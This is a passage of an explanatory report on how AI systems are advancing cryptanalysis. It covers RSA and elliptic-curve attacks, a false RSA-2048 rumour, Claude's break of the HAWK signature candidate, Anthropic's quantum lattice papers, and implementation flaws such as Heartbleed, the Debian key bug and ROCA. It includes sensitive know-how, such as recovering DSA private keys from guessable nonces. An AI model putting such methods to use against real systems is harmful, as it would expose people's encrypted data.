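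The attack on a 1,024-bit key took about 1,380 core-years, as Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports, while factoring the key would take at least 500,000. For 2,048-bit keys, the work falls from 2^112 operations to 2^90, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. But few services accept the raw numbers the attack needs. One exception is Privacy Pass, which lets people pass website checks anonymously. Attacking it would take about 2^43 tokens, roughly nine trillion, and most operators change their keys regularly.

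The researchers wrote all their code by hand. One of them, Nadia Heninger, said AI tools and GPUs would "almost certainly" reduce the cost further. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that by early November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with researchers from the same two institutions, had improved the best known attack on certain 1,024-bit signatures by a factor of 1,600. The agents showed that padding stops helping if the attacker controls about half or more of the padded block. They also made it about 30 times cheaper to factor each additional 1,024-bit key in an attack on many keys at once. Neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more, but both are mathematical advances, whereas the September records were engineering.

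### The RSA-2048 rumour

The late-November rumour started with a blog comment. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that he had heard "many, many rumors" that one or both leading laboratories had "Factoring in P", a factoring algorithm that runs in polynomial time. He added that he didn't know how much to believe the rumours. He later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026).

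On 28 November an app developer, Franz Bruckhoff, posted that he had heard a laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. Musk replied the next day, bringing the claim to a much larger audience, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. Weis happened to post a link to CIRG's new website the same day. Because he had factored the 896-bit number, onlookers assumed that Anthropic had broken RSA-2048, CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* reports. Weis replied that CIRG was independent and that his post was not an announcement, according to The Tech Portal. By Monday, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was examining the claim.

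Part of the story was true. Aaronson had also written on 27 November that a major theoretical result in codebreaking was coming but would not immediately endanger deployed systems. That fits the lattice papers Anthropic released three days later, which had nothing to do with RSA. People dropped a qualification each time they retold the story, until they were saying "cracked" instead of "theoretical".

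Even "Factoring in P" would not necessarily have let anyone break a real key, because a polynomial-time algorithm can still be slower than the number field sieve at 2,048 bits.

A laboratory that could break RSA-2048 could have proved it in one short post by publishing a factor of the 617-digit challenge number. The number is public, so anyone can check a claimed factor by division. Lu had posted a factor of a smaller challenge number in September, giving 130 digits and the words "divides RSA-260". Readers confirmed the claim without knowing his method, and Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, added the prime to a public catalogue the next day. A valid forged signature would also have been proof, if sceptics had chosen the sentence to be signed and a public key whose owner was not involved. Nobody produced a factor of RSA-2048 or a forged signature of this kind.

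Silence from AI companies is weaker evidence, because a company that had found a break might keep it private while warning those at risk. Two days after the rumour collapsed, it emerged that AI companies had been doing this with a different discovery.

### The warning about elliptic curves

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. They added that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A US official said the warning was not about Anthropic's lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* attributes the unpublished findings to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

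The agencies named no algorithm, so outsiders have had to infer which one is affected. The NSA told operators of national security systems that couldn't yet adopt post-quantum methods to use the strongest older methods it approves. These include RSA with at least 3,072 bits and the 384-bit curve P-384, but not P-256. Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes this as a sign that an AI system has found an algorithm that could threaten some curves, and that AI has made no comparable progress on factoring (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026).

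The NSA's list is weak evidence by itself. It dates from 2015, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't describe any of the excluded algorithms as broken or weakened, and that the NSA had not approved them for these systems anyway. The browser makers' reaction is stronger evidence. A day later, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027, though it will still accept P-384 and RSA. About a quarter of unexpired web certificates come from authorities with P-256 keys, according to Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, so Google is unlikely to have made this change over a vague worry. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had not seen the findings but understood them to be a substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis, meaning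 attacks that run on ordinary computers (Infobae, *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad*, 2026).

A moderate improvement in attacks could plausibly threaten 256-bit curves but not 384-bit ones. If a new attack took about the cube root of the number of points on the curve in operations, instead of the square root, the total would fall from 2^128 to about 2^85 for a 256-bit curve, and from 2^192 to 2^128 for a 384-bit one. A machine that matched the Bitcoin network's pace could do 2^85 operations in 11 hours, but 2^128 would remain far out of reach. The cube root is only an illustration, since a real attack, if there is one, could need a quite different number of operations.

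Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew of the attack. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list, restored RSA and advised suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. Wang also doubts that the NSA could be confident P-384 would survive improvements to the attack if it had learned of the attack only in recent weeks. But the NSA may not be confident, since it offers P-384 only as a stopgap and wants everyone to move to post-quantum methods at once. The agency's stated reason in 2015 was progress in quantum computing, and Wang has no direct evidence of a secret attack.

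The NSA supplied the starting values for the standard elliptic curves in the 1990s without saying where they came from, so some cryptographers feared it had chosen curves with a hidden flaw. In October 2026, a Claude model took less than half an hour to trace five of the values to an ordinary random-number generator in an old programming library. *Claude разгадал 25-летнюю загадку АНБ и обнаружил источник секретных чисел* (2026) reports that the model found an exact match for P-256 on the 1,842nd candidate. This makes deliberate sabotage less likely, but a better algorithm could still break a curve that was chosen in good faith.

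Someone who recovered a certificate authority's P-256 key could issue false certificates for any website. Breaking elliptic-curve key agreement would also expose recorded traffic, unless the connection used ML-KEM as well and ML-KEM remained unbroken.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. For factoring, it relies on repeating patterns. The successive powers of 5 leave these remainders after division by 33:

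5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1

After that the list starts again, so its period is 10. The fifth power leaves a remainder of 23. Squaring the fifth power gives the tenth, which leaves 1, so 23² also leaves 1 when divided by 33. Therefore 23² − 1 = (23 − 1) × (23 + 1) = 22 × 24 is a multiple of 33. The number 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24 shares the factor 3. Some starting numbers fail, and the user then tries another.

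For a 2,048-bit number, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can compute the remainders for a huge combination of exponents at once, but measuring immediately would give only one remainder at random, as in Grover's search. Before measuring, Shor's algorithm applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes add up at values related to the period and nearly cancel elsewhere. A few measurements are then usually enough to work out the period.

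On an elliptic curve, the public key Q is d copies of the starting point P, where d is the private key. The algorithm computes x copies of P plus y copies of Q for many pairs (x, y). The result stays the same if x rises by d and y falls by 1, and the algorithm uses this repeating pattern to find d.

The estimated size of the machine has fallen dramatically, mostly because researchers have found more economical circuits and error correction.

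| Year of estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | RSA-2048 | About a billion | About a day |
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under a million | Under a week |
| 2026 | 256-bit curve, superconducting qubits | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| 2026 | 256-bit curve, neutral atoms | 26,000 | A few days |

Craig Gidney of Google made the 2025 estimate and co-wrote the one from 2019. Both times, he assumed hardware on which one operation in a thousand goes wrong. The 2025 method takes longer to run but needs fewer qubits, because it stores idle qubits more densely, prepares the special states that some operations consume more efficiently, and does much of the arithmetic approximately, an idea that a French team had published in 2024.

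Another Google team made the 2026 estimate for superconducting qubits, and researchers at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic made the one for neutral atoms. The neutral-atom machine could be much smaller because its qubits can move, which allows more efficient error-correcting codes, but each operation is slower. Elliptic curves are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA because their keys are much shorter. A 256-bit curve is roughly as strong as 3,072-bit RSA against ordinary computers, but breaking it takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking even 2,048-bit RSA.

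Nobody has built a quantum computer that could run any of these attacks. Metz reports that some scientists expect one before the end of the decade, while others think it may never arrive. AI could bring the date forward even without better hardware, because circuits and error-correcting codes are mathematical, and a model can search for better ones just as it searches for attacks on ciphers.

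## Can AI break the encryption designed to resist quantum computers?

No publicly known attack found by AI would help break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main standards meant to resist quantum computers, at the key sizes in use. Both rely on lattices, and AI has had more success with other attacks on lattice-based cryptography. In July 2026 a Claude model greatly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a further standard. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November is useless against real keys, but it makes the kind of lattice behind both standards look less safe in the long run.

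### Equations with small errors

ML-KEM hides its secret in a list of equations that are nearly all slightly wrong. Ngo's *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli* gives a tiny example with two secret numbers, x and y. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 11.

| Exact equations | With small errors |
|---|---|
| 5x + 2y = 5 | 5x + 2y = 6 |
| x − 3y = 4 | x − 3y = 4 |
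| 4x + 7y = 7 | 4x + 7y = 6 |

The method taught at school solves the exact equations and gives x = 2 and y = 3. The version with errors is an example of learning with errors, or LWE, and the school method fails on it. Solving the first two equations as if they were exact gives x = 8 and y = 5. Putting those values into the third equation gives 1 instead of 6, which is as far off as a number can be in this arithmetic. The method fails because it multiplies equations and adds them together, which makes the errors grow.

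With only two unknowns, an attacker can try all 121 pairs. Five of them fit every equation to within 1, and one wrong pair, (3, 7), fits better than the true secret. The attacker would need a few more equations to be sure. ML-KEM has between 512 and 1,024 unknowns, far too many for trial and error.

The flawed equations are the public key, and x and y are the private key. To send one bit, someone adds up a random selection of the equations. If the bit is 1, they also add 5, about half of 11, to the right-hand side. The first two equations add up to 6x − y = 10, so for a 1 the sender transmits the coefficients 6 and −1 and the number 4, the remainder when 15 is divided by 11. The private key's owner works out 6 × 2 − 3 = 9 and subtracts it from 4 to get −5, which is the same as 6 in this arithmetic. That is close to half of 11, so the bit is 1. For a 0, the sender would have transmitted 10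 instead of 4, and the owner would have got 1, which is close to zero. ML-KEM uses a more efficient form of this idea to send a 256-bit key.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually skewed. Each point is a sum of whole-number multiples of a few fixed arrows. In the example, two of the arrows are the columns of coefficients, (5, 1, 4) and (2, −3, 7), and the others are steps of 11 in each direction, which don't change any remainder. The exact right-hand sides, (5, 4, 7), form a lattice point. The published ones, (6, 4, 6), form a point slightly off the lattice, and the attacker has to work out which lattice point it came from. This is easy in three dimensions, but in several hundred the best general methods take exponential time, even on a quantum computer.

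### What algebraic structure saves

The coefficients of the equations for 768 unknowns fill a 768 × 768 grid, which would take up about 885 kilobytes if the equations were unrelated. ML-KEM divides the grid into nine blocks of 256 × 256 and builds each block from its first row. Each new row is the previous one shifted by one place, and the number that drops off the end moves to the front with its sign changed. With rows of four numbers, for example, (3, 1, 4, 2) is followed by (−2, 3, 1, 4) and then (−4, −2, 3, 1). The nine first rows, which contain 2,304 numbers in total, therefore determine the whole grid.

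The block size, 256, is called the degree and written n. The number of blocks along each side is the rank, k. Lattices built this way are structured lattices, or more precisely module lattices. An unstructured lattice has no such pattern.

Both kinds of scheme can replace the grid with a short random seed, but a structured scheme also gets 256 usable numbers from a combination that gives an unstructured scheme only one. FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured scheme, sends about 31,000 bytes to agree on a key, while ML-KEM sends 2,272 at a comparable security level. The pattern also speeds up the arithmetic. Patton and Schwabe say lattice methods often need no more processor time than elliptic curves.

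The pattern is a risk because it is a symmetry of the lattice. Shifting any lattice point in the same way gives another lattice point, so an attacker who finds one short arrow immediately has 255 more. ML-KEM's designers estimated its security as if the pattern weren't there, because the best attacks they knew of didn't use it. But a February 2026 paper uses it to save a few bits against ML-KEM, according to Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer and persistent critic of how NIST chose its lattice standards (*Understanding lattice risks*, cr.yp.to blog, 2026).

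### The attack on HAWK

A symmetry in HAWK turned out to weaken it by much more than a few bits. In May 2026, HAWK was one of nine candidates to reach the third round of NIST's competition for additional signature schemes, and the only one that used lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026).

HAWK disguises the simplest lattice, the square grid of whole-number points. In two dimensions, the key's owner might choose the arrows (5, 3) and (3, 2), which generate the whole grid. The public key gives the lengths of the arrows and the angle between them, but not their coordinates. To forge signatures, an attacker has to recover the grid's axes. This is easy in two dimensions because twice the first arrow minus three times the second is (1, 0), an arrow of length 1. In hundreds of dimensions, it is a hard problem known as lattice isomorphism.

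Before Anthropic's work, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that one extra symmetry of the disguised grid would make key recovery much easier, by reducing it to finding a short arrow in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. As a rough illustration, swapping the two axes of a square grid leaves only the points on the diagonal in place, and those points form a one-dimensional lattice inside the two-dimensional one. Van Gent and Pulles didn't have a suitable symmetry for HAWK, so their result did not affect it at the time.

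Claude Mythos Preview found one. Anthropic says HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Their human supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on matters such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking.

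For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target for attackers, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Claude recovered keys that could sign messages for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server. It adds that a separate team using GPT-5.6 also made progress against HAWK by a different mathematical route.

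The attack still cannot practically break the versions of HAWK meant for real use, because it takes exponential time. Anthropic says it halves the key strength, which the designers could offset by doubling the size of the keys. But larger keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Matthew Green judged in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that HAWK was now very unlikely to become a standard. Mandich wrote on 30 July in *The Era of Mathematical Zero Days* (2026) that HAWK had been in the third round "until yesterday". This implies that it had left the competition, though Mandich writes for a security vendor, not for NIST.

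Green rated this result well above the attack on seven-round AES. It worried him because Claude needed no new mathematics and had only applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. The attack doesn't carry over to ML-KEM, ML-DSA or Falcon (a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising as FN-DSA), because those depend on different problems. But they too have had only a limited number of expert reviewers, and another thorough search could find something they missed.

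### The quantum route into lattices

The HAWK attack runs on ordinary computers. Researchers looking for a quantum attack on lattices have focused much of their effort on the dihedral coset problem.

The attacker receives quantum samples, each an equal combination of two numbers, r and r + s. Here s is the secret, and r is chosen at random for each sample. The numbers wrap round at some limit N, like the hours on a clock. Measuring a sample straight away gives one random number, which reveals nothing about s.

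A quantum Fourier transform turns each sample into a single qubit with a known random label, k, and an unknown angle of ks/N of a full turn. Suppose N is 16. If the label is 8, the angle is half a turn when s is odd and a whole number of turns when s is even, so measuring the qubit gives the last bit of s. Only one label in 16 is an 8, but the attacker can make more by combining qubits. Combining qubits labelled 13 and 5 gives a qubit whose label is equally likely to be their difference, 8, or their sum, 18, which wraps round to 2.

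Greg Kuperberg turned this trick into an algorithm in which the attacker repeatedly combines qubits to reach a useful label. For a secret of n bits, it takes roughly 2^√n steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent. Oded Regev had shown that a good enough algorithm for the dihedral problem would also solve LWE. Kuperberg's isn't good enough, because converting a lattice in n dimensions gives a dihedral problem whose secret has about n² bits. The square root of n² is n, so the attack still takes exponential time.

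Some variants of the puzzle are easier. In *A Quasi-polynomial Time Algorithm for the Extrapolated Dihedral Coset Problem* (2025), Bai, Jangir and colleagues solved one of them when the limit is a power of two. A quasi-polynomial number of steps, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2^n. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) extends the result to number systems with the kind of shift symmetry found in structured lattices. But its algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of samples, and an ML-KEM public key gives an attacker only a small, fixed number of equations.

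### Daniel Simon's claim

In August 2026, a draft by Daniel Simon, a cryptographer at Amazon Web Services, briefly seemed to solve the whole problem. "A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem" appeared in a public archive of unreviewed cryptography papers on 6 August (fprox (2026), *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*). Researchers took it seriously because Simon's 1994 algorithm had led Peter Shor to his method for factoring.

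A correct proof would have most directly threatened schemes built on unstructured lattices, such as FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE. It would have threatened ML-KEM, which uses the structured version, Module-LWE, nearly as directly. PostQuantum's *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes a recent proof by Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng that connects Module-LWE to a structured form of the dihedral problem, in a setting close to ML-KEM's.

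Even if the algorithm had been correct, it might have been impractical, because it needed more than n^13 samples on top of its other computing requirements. The n in the draft is a different quantity from the 768 in ML-KEM-768, and nobody had worked out how to convert one into the other. Some commentators were therefore wrong to put 768 into the formula and report the result as the amount of work needed to break ML-KEM-768.

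By 10 August Daniel Apon, a cryptographer at the defence company Anduril, had concluded that one of the proof's main steps was false. Simon posted a revised draft the next day, and Apon answered the same night with a one-page counterexample. AI had a minor role in the checking. Elena Kirshanova, whose earlier work Simon had built on, reported that an AI-assisted analysis had flagged a possible bug in another step.

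On 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry went further and showed that the problem was in the algorithm itself, so a better proof could not fix it. After an early stage, the algorithm uses only roughly the first third of the digits in each qubit's label. The discarded digits matter because the qubit's angle is ks/N of a turn, so even a small change in the label k can move it a long way round the circle. They proved that any algorithm of this general type that keeps so little of the label has almost no chance of learning the last bit of the secret. Simon's algorithm therefore either gives wrong answers or takes at least about 2^(n/9) steps. They also released code for checking the argument in Lean.

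Bernstein (2026) compared that figure with his estimate for an older approach, around 2^(2n/9), which is larger. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Simon's algorithm is slower than existing ones, but it does show that the algorithm isn't polynomial, which was the central claim. Simon added a note about the refutation in October and posted another revision, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their result.

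Claims like this have a poor record. Yilei Chen withdrew a similar one in 2024, days after posting it, when other researchers found a mistake. PostQuantum reviewed a four-part 2026 paper that claimed to break ML-KEM and found basic mathematical errors in its central quantum algorithm.

### Anthropic's four papers

The results that Anthropic released on 30 November have a better chance of holding up. An internal Claude research model found them, and AI models also wrote Lean versions of the proofs, according to Exame's *Claude descobre como atacar (em teoria) a criptografia do futuro* (2026). Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. CIRG, a review panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its first assessment on the day of the release and reported no errors.

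The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of Module-LWE. CIRG states its running time as

n^(poly(k) log n),

where n is the degree, k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For any fixed rank, that is quasi-polynomial in n. The best earlier attacks took exponential time.

Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* why this surprised people. The most practical attacks on structured lattices ignore the structure, on the assumption that it doesn't help the attacker. The new paper claims that a structured lattice of extremely high degree is easier to break than an unstructured one of similar size, at least when the structure is the type the NIST standards use. One of the researchers who read the paper before its release told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical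 way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that it was a surprise "as a theoretical matter".

The results don't include a better attack for ordinary computers. Anthropic told the group that it had found no such improvement against any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not, and no quantum improvement against unstructured ones. (The slightly faster classical attacks that build on the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis are separate work.)

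### Why n^(log n) is misleading

CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, under assumptions that favoured the attacker. The formula n^(log n) on its own gives a much smaller number. ML-KEM has a degree of 256, and the logarithm of 256 to base 2 is 8, so n^(log n) is 256^8, or 2^64. The Bitcoin network does that many hashes in less than a second.

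Both can be true because the exponent in the formula can include any constant and also contains a polynomial in the rank. If together these multiply the exponent by 16, the number of steps at n = 256 rises from 2^64 to 2^1024. The table below uses 16 as an example and compares the result with a hypothetical older attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps.

| Degree n | n^(log n) | Exponent 16 times larger | Older attack, 2^(n/2) |
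|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^1024 | 2^128 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^1600 | 2^512 |
| 4,096 | 2^144 | 2^2304 | 2^2048 |
| 16,384 | 2^196 | 2^3136 | 2^8192 |

In this example, the new attack overtakes the old one at a degree of about 4,800, where both need roughly 2^2400 operations.

For comparison, Lloyd's limit on what the whole universe could have computed since the Big Bang is about 2^400 operations, so no machine, quantum or not, could run the attack in its present form. A better algorithm could need far fewer operations without breaking any law of physics.

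NPR reported the figure as 2^1000 qubits and said that such a machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, but the group's estimate counts operations. A quantum computer reuses its qubits, just as an ordinary computer reuses its memory, so the number of operations does not directly determine the size of the machine. The attack is impractical either way, but a reader who thinks in qubits might expect better hardware to make it practical, when an attacker needs a better algorithm.

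### Degree and rank

ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing the rank while keeping the degree fixed at 256. The new algorithm's advantage appears when the degree grows, so CIRG's warning about longer keys applies only to scaling the standards up by increasing the degree.

Raising the rank makes the new attack even slower, because the rank is part of the exponent. If poly(k) were k², going from ML-KEM-512 (rank 2) to ML-KEM-1024 (rank 4) would quadruple the exponent. The actual polynomial could be quite different, but it also increases with the rank.

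There is more reason for concern about FN-DSA, because it gets stronger by raising the degree, from 512 to 1,024. It also relies on a different problem, NTRU, instead of Module-LWE. Ryan includes it among the standards whose security researchers should now reassess, though he says that none of them is broken. He also warns that the size of the errors and the number at which the arithmetic wraps round can determine whether an attack on module lattices works, so the degree and rank aren't enough to tell whether a scheme is vulnerable.

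Future improvements to the attack matter in practice if they reduce the computation needed at degree 256. Improvements that only slow its growth as the degree increases could continue for years without affecting any messages. The figure of 2^1000 is for the first version of a new idea, and first versions are often inefficient, although the AI-assisted estimate behind it already includes some attempts at optimisation.

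### Stronger grounds for unstructured lattices

The other three papers received less attention. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the collection shows how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refines estimates of how well existing techniques work. The results that link one problem to another are reductions, like Rabin's proof about factoring.

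CIRG concluded that these findings strengthen the theoretical basis of unstructured lattices. It also treated Anthropic's failure to find a quantum attack on them as "meaningful evidence" of their security. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the model tried, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish that information with their results. Claude's first attempts on AES ended with the claim that there was nothing to find, which is a reason for caution here.

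Using an unstructured lattice does not guarantee security either. Bernstein showed that an official security claim for one version of FrodoKEM was false. If someone sent 2^40 messages to the same public key, an attacker with a large but feasible amount of computing power could decrypt one of them. The weakness arose because the designers had claimed more than they had proved, not because of algebraic structure. They replaced that version.

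### How far to trust structured lattices

Anthropic still rates ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods available, but says the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Anews, *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption*, 2026). It calls them a limited signal that someone may find further weaknesses. CIRG takes a similar position and wants organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer operations than the new attack needs. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that the finding was no reason to panic about banking systems, and that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to keep attacking.

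Bernstein is more pessimistic, and gave his reasons in June, before the November papers appeared. His main argument is historical. In 2009 Craig Gentry published a scheme for computing on encrypted data that used ideal lattices, which are module lattices of rank 1. The scheme turned out to be vulnerable to a polynomial-time quantum attack when used with the standard choice of structure. Ring-LWE, the rank-1 version of LWE, came with a proof that breaking it would be at least as hard as solving the worst cases of certain problems on ideal lattices. As attacks on those problems have improved, the proof has come to provide less assurance, although nobody has shown that Ring-LWE itself is weak.

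ML-KEM's designers moved to higher ranks in 2017, citing the attacks on rank 1. Bernstein asked whether the attacks would stay confined to rank 1. The two cases were never sharply separated, because Martin Albrecht and Amit Deo had shown that a Module-LWE problem can be converted into a Ring-LWE problem with a much larger wrap-round number and more error, as *Beyond LWE* describes. The November algorithm now covers every fixed rank. In theory, then, higher rank no longer forces a quantum attack to take exponential time, though at real sizes it may still make attacks much harder.

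He also points to the security that lattice schemes have steadily lost to ordinary attacks. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a lattice of dimension 256 would take about 2^150 operations. A series of later papers each lowered the estimates by a few bits, and FrodoKEM, which grew out of that proposal, now uses dimensions of 640 and above. Two more papers claimed small speedups in late 2025. At three bits per paper, reducing a 256-bit security level to 128 bits would take more than forty papers, which is slow if people do the work. An AI system that found one such improvement a week would need less than a year, but only if the improvements kept coming and could all be combined.

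The proofs that connect LWE to worst-case lattice problems don't remove the worry. According to Bernstein, nobody has a complete proof of this kind for a dimension below 10,000, even for the simpler unstructured case, and the largest version of ML-KEM has dimension 1,024. When defenders of ML-KEM cite such a theorem, they are therefore citing a result about a much larger system. The evidence for ML-KEM's security at its actual size is that many experts, and now at least one AI company, have tried to break it and failed.

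Green thinks this is less reassuring than it sounds, because too few people have ever worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography. He sees lattices and error-correcting codes as especially open to new attacks. NIST has chosen HQC, a scheme based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC would survive a break of lattices, but Green considers error-correcting codes under-studied too.

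Signatures have a safer fallback in schemes that need only hash functions. The Block quotes the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake as saying that the November papers vindicated his and Bitcoin's plans to rely on hashes. Hash functions can't replace ML-KEM for key agreement, though, and computing on encrypted data needs even more mathematical structure. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin responded to the papers by calling for new mathematical foundations for that kind of computing, "at least as a backup".

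## Can AI get at encrypted data without breaking the cipher?

Yes. The software, chips and people around a cipher are easier to attack than the cipher, and AI systems are already good at finding flaws in the software. In 2025 and 2026 they found dozens of flaws in the libraries that carry out encryption, none of them in the design of a cipher. A few of these flaws would have let an attacker impersonate a secure website.

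### Where secrets leak

Programmers must turn a cipher into working software before it can protect data. As Schneier explains in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, they then embed that software in a larger system, which depends on an operating system, hardware and a network, and users configure and operate it. Secrets have leaked at each of these layers.

| Layer | Documented case | Assumption that failed |
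|---|---|---|
| Protocol design | KRACK (2017): an attacker could make Wi-Fi devices reuse numbers meant to be used only once | A device installs each session key only once |
| Library code | Heartbleed (2014): OpenSSL sent out pieces of a server's memory | A message is as long as it claims to be |
| Random numbers | Debian (2006–2008): OpenSSL could make only 32,768 keys of each kind | The generator receives unpredictable input |
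| Key generation | ROCA (2017): a chip maker's library chose RSA primes with a hidden pattern | A certified chip picks its primes at random |
| Side channels | Brumley and Boneh (2003) worked out a web server's RSA key from its response times | Response times reveal nothing about the key |
| Key storage | Hackers with a stolen Microsoft signing key read email at 22 organisations (2023) | The key can't leave the company's protected systems |
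| Endpoints | EncroChat (2020): French police put malware on encrypted phones and read the messages there | The phone runs only its owner's software |
| People | US officials added a journalist to a Signal group about air strikes (2025) | Everyone in the group is meant to be there |

Heartbleed came from a missing length check in OpenSSL, the library that many web servers use for TLS. One side of a connection can send a short message and ask for it back to confirm that the connection still works. The sender specifies the message's length, and OpenSSL returned that many bytes without checking how many had arrived. An attacker could send one byte, give its length as 64 kilobytes, and get back nearly 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

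About 17% of secure web servers had the faulty code when Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it. Cloudflare doubted that private keys would leak this way and invited people to try to extract one from a test server. Participants succeeded the same day.

### How Debian lost 113 bits

In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed two lines from its copy of OpenSSL because a checking tool had flagged them. One of the lines fed unpredictable data into the random-number generator. Without it, the only input that still varied was the process number Linux assigns to each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values.

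That is 2^15, so a 128-bit key from this generator had at most 15 bits of security. At a billion trials a second, an attacker would find it in 33 microseconds instead of 10^22 years. With hardware as efficient as a modern Bitcoin miner, the search would take 3 × 10^-7 joules instead of 3 × 10^27. Process numbers start low each time a computer boots, so a key created during start-up might be one of only a few thousand.

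An RSA key takes longer to find, because the attacker has to generate all the possible keys and look for the victim's public key among them. At half a second per key, one processor core could generate all 32,768 in under five hours. Each processor type and key length needs its own list, but that multiplies the work by only a small factor.

Even a key created on another computer became unsafe if its owner used it on a Debian machine to sign messages with a method called DSA. Each DSA signature includes the number s = (H + xr)/k, where H is the message's fingerprint, x is the private key, r is another part of the signature and k is a fresh random number. Someone who guesses k knows everything in the equation except x, and can solve for it.

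The fault went unnoticed for 20 months because each key looked random by itself. A neural network trained on the keys' bits would have had the same difficulty as one trained on AES ciphertext. The error was visible in the source code, though, and people now use language models to search source code for errors. Correcting the code didn't fix the keys already in use, so their owners had to replace them.

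### ROCA

The German chip maker Infineon supplied a library that generated RSA keys inside smart cards and security chips. To save time, the library built each prime so that, when divided by M, a product of small primes, it left the same remainder as some power of 65,537. If M were 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large prime could leave any of 48 remainders, but powers of 65,537 leave only 12 of them. For 2,048-bit keys, M was the product of the first 126 primes, and each 1,024-bit prime had only about 308 bits of randomness.

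The pattern let an attacker avoid guessing all 308 bits, which nobody can do. In 1996 Don Coppersmith had published a way to factor an RSA number quickly given enough information about one of its primes, such as the prime's remainder after division by a large number. The pattern left so few possible remainders that an attacker could try them all.

Matúš Nemec and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, estimated that breaking an affected 2,048-bit key would take about 140 core-years and cost at most $40,000. Factoring an ordinary 2,048-bit key would cost a trillion times as much at the prices Eric Lu paid to factor RSA-260. Infineon's chips had passed official security certification, but Estonia still had to replace the certificates on some 750,000 identity cards.

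### A year of AI searches in OpenSSL

In one week of August 2025, an AI system built by the security company AISLE found three flaws in OpenSSL. One was a timing side channel in the code for SM2, a Chinese signature standard, according to the company's own account (Fort, *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*).

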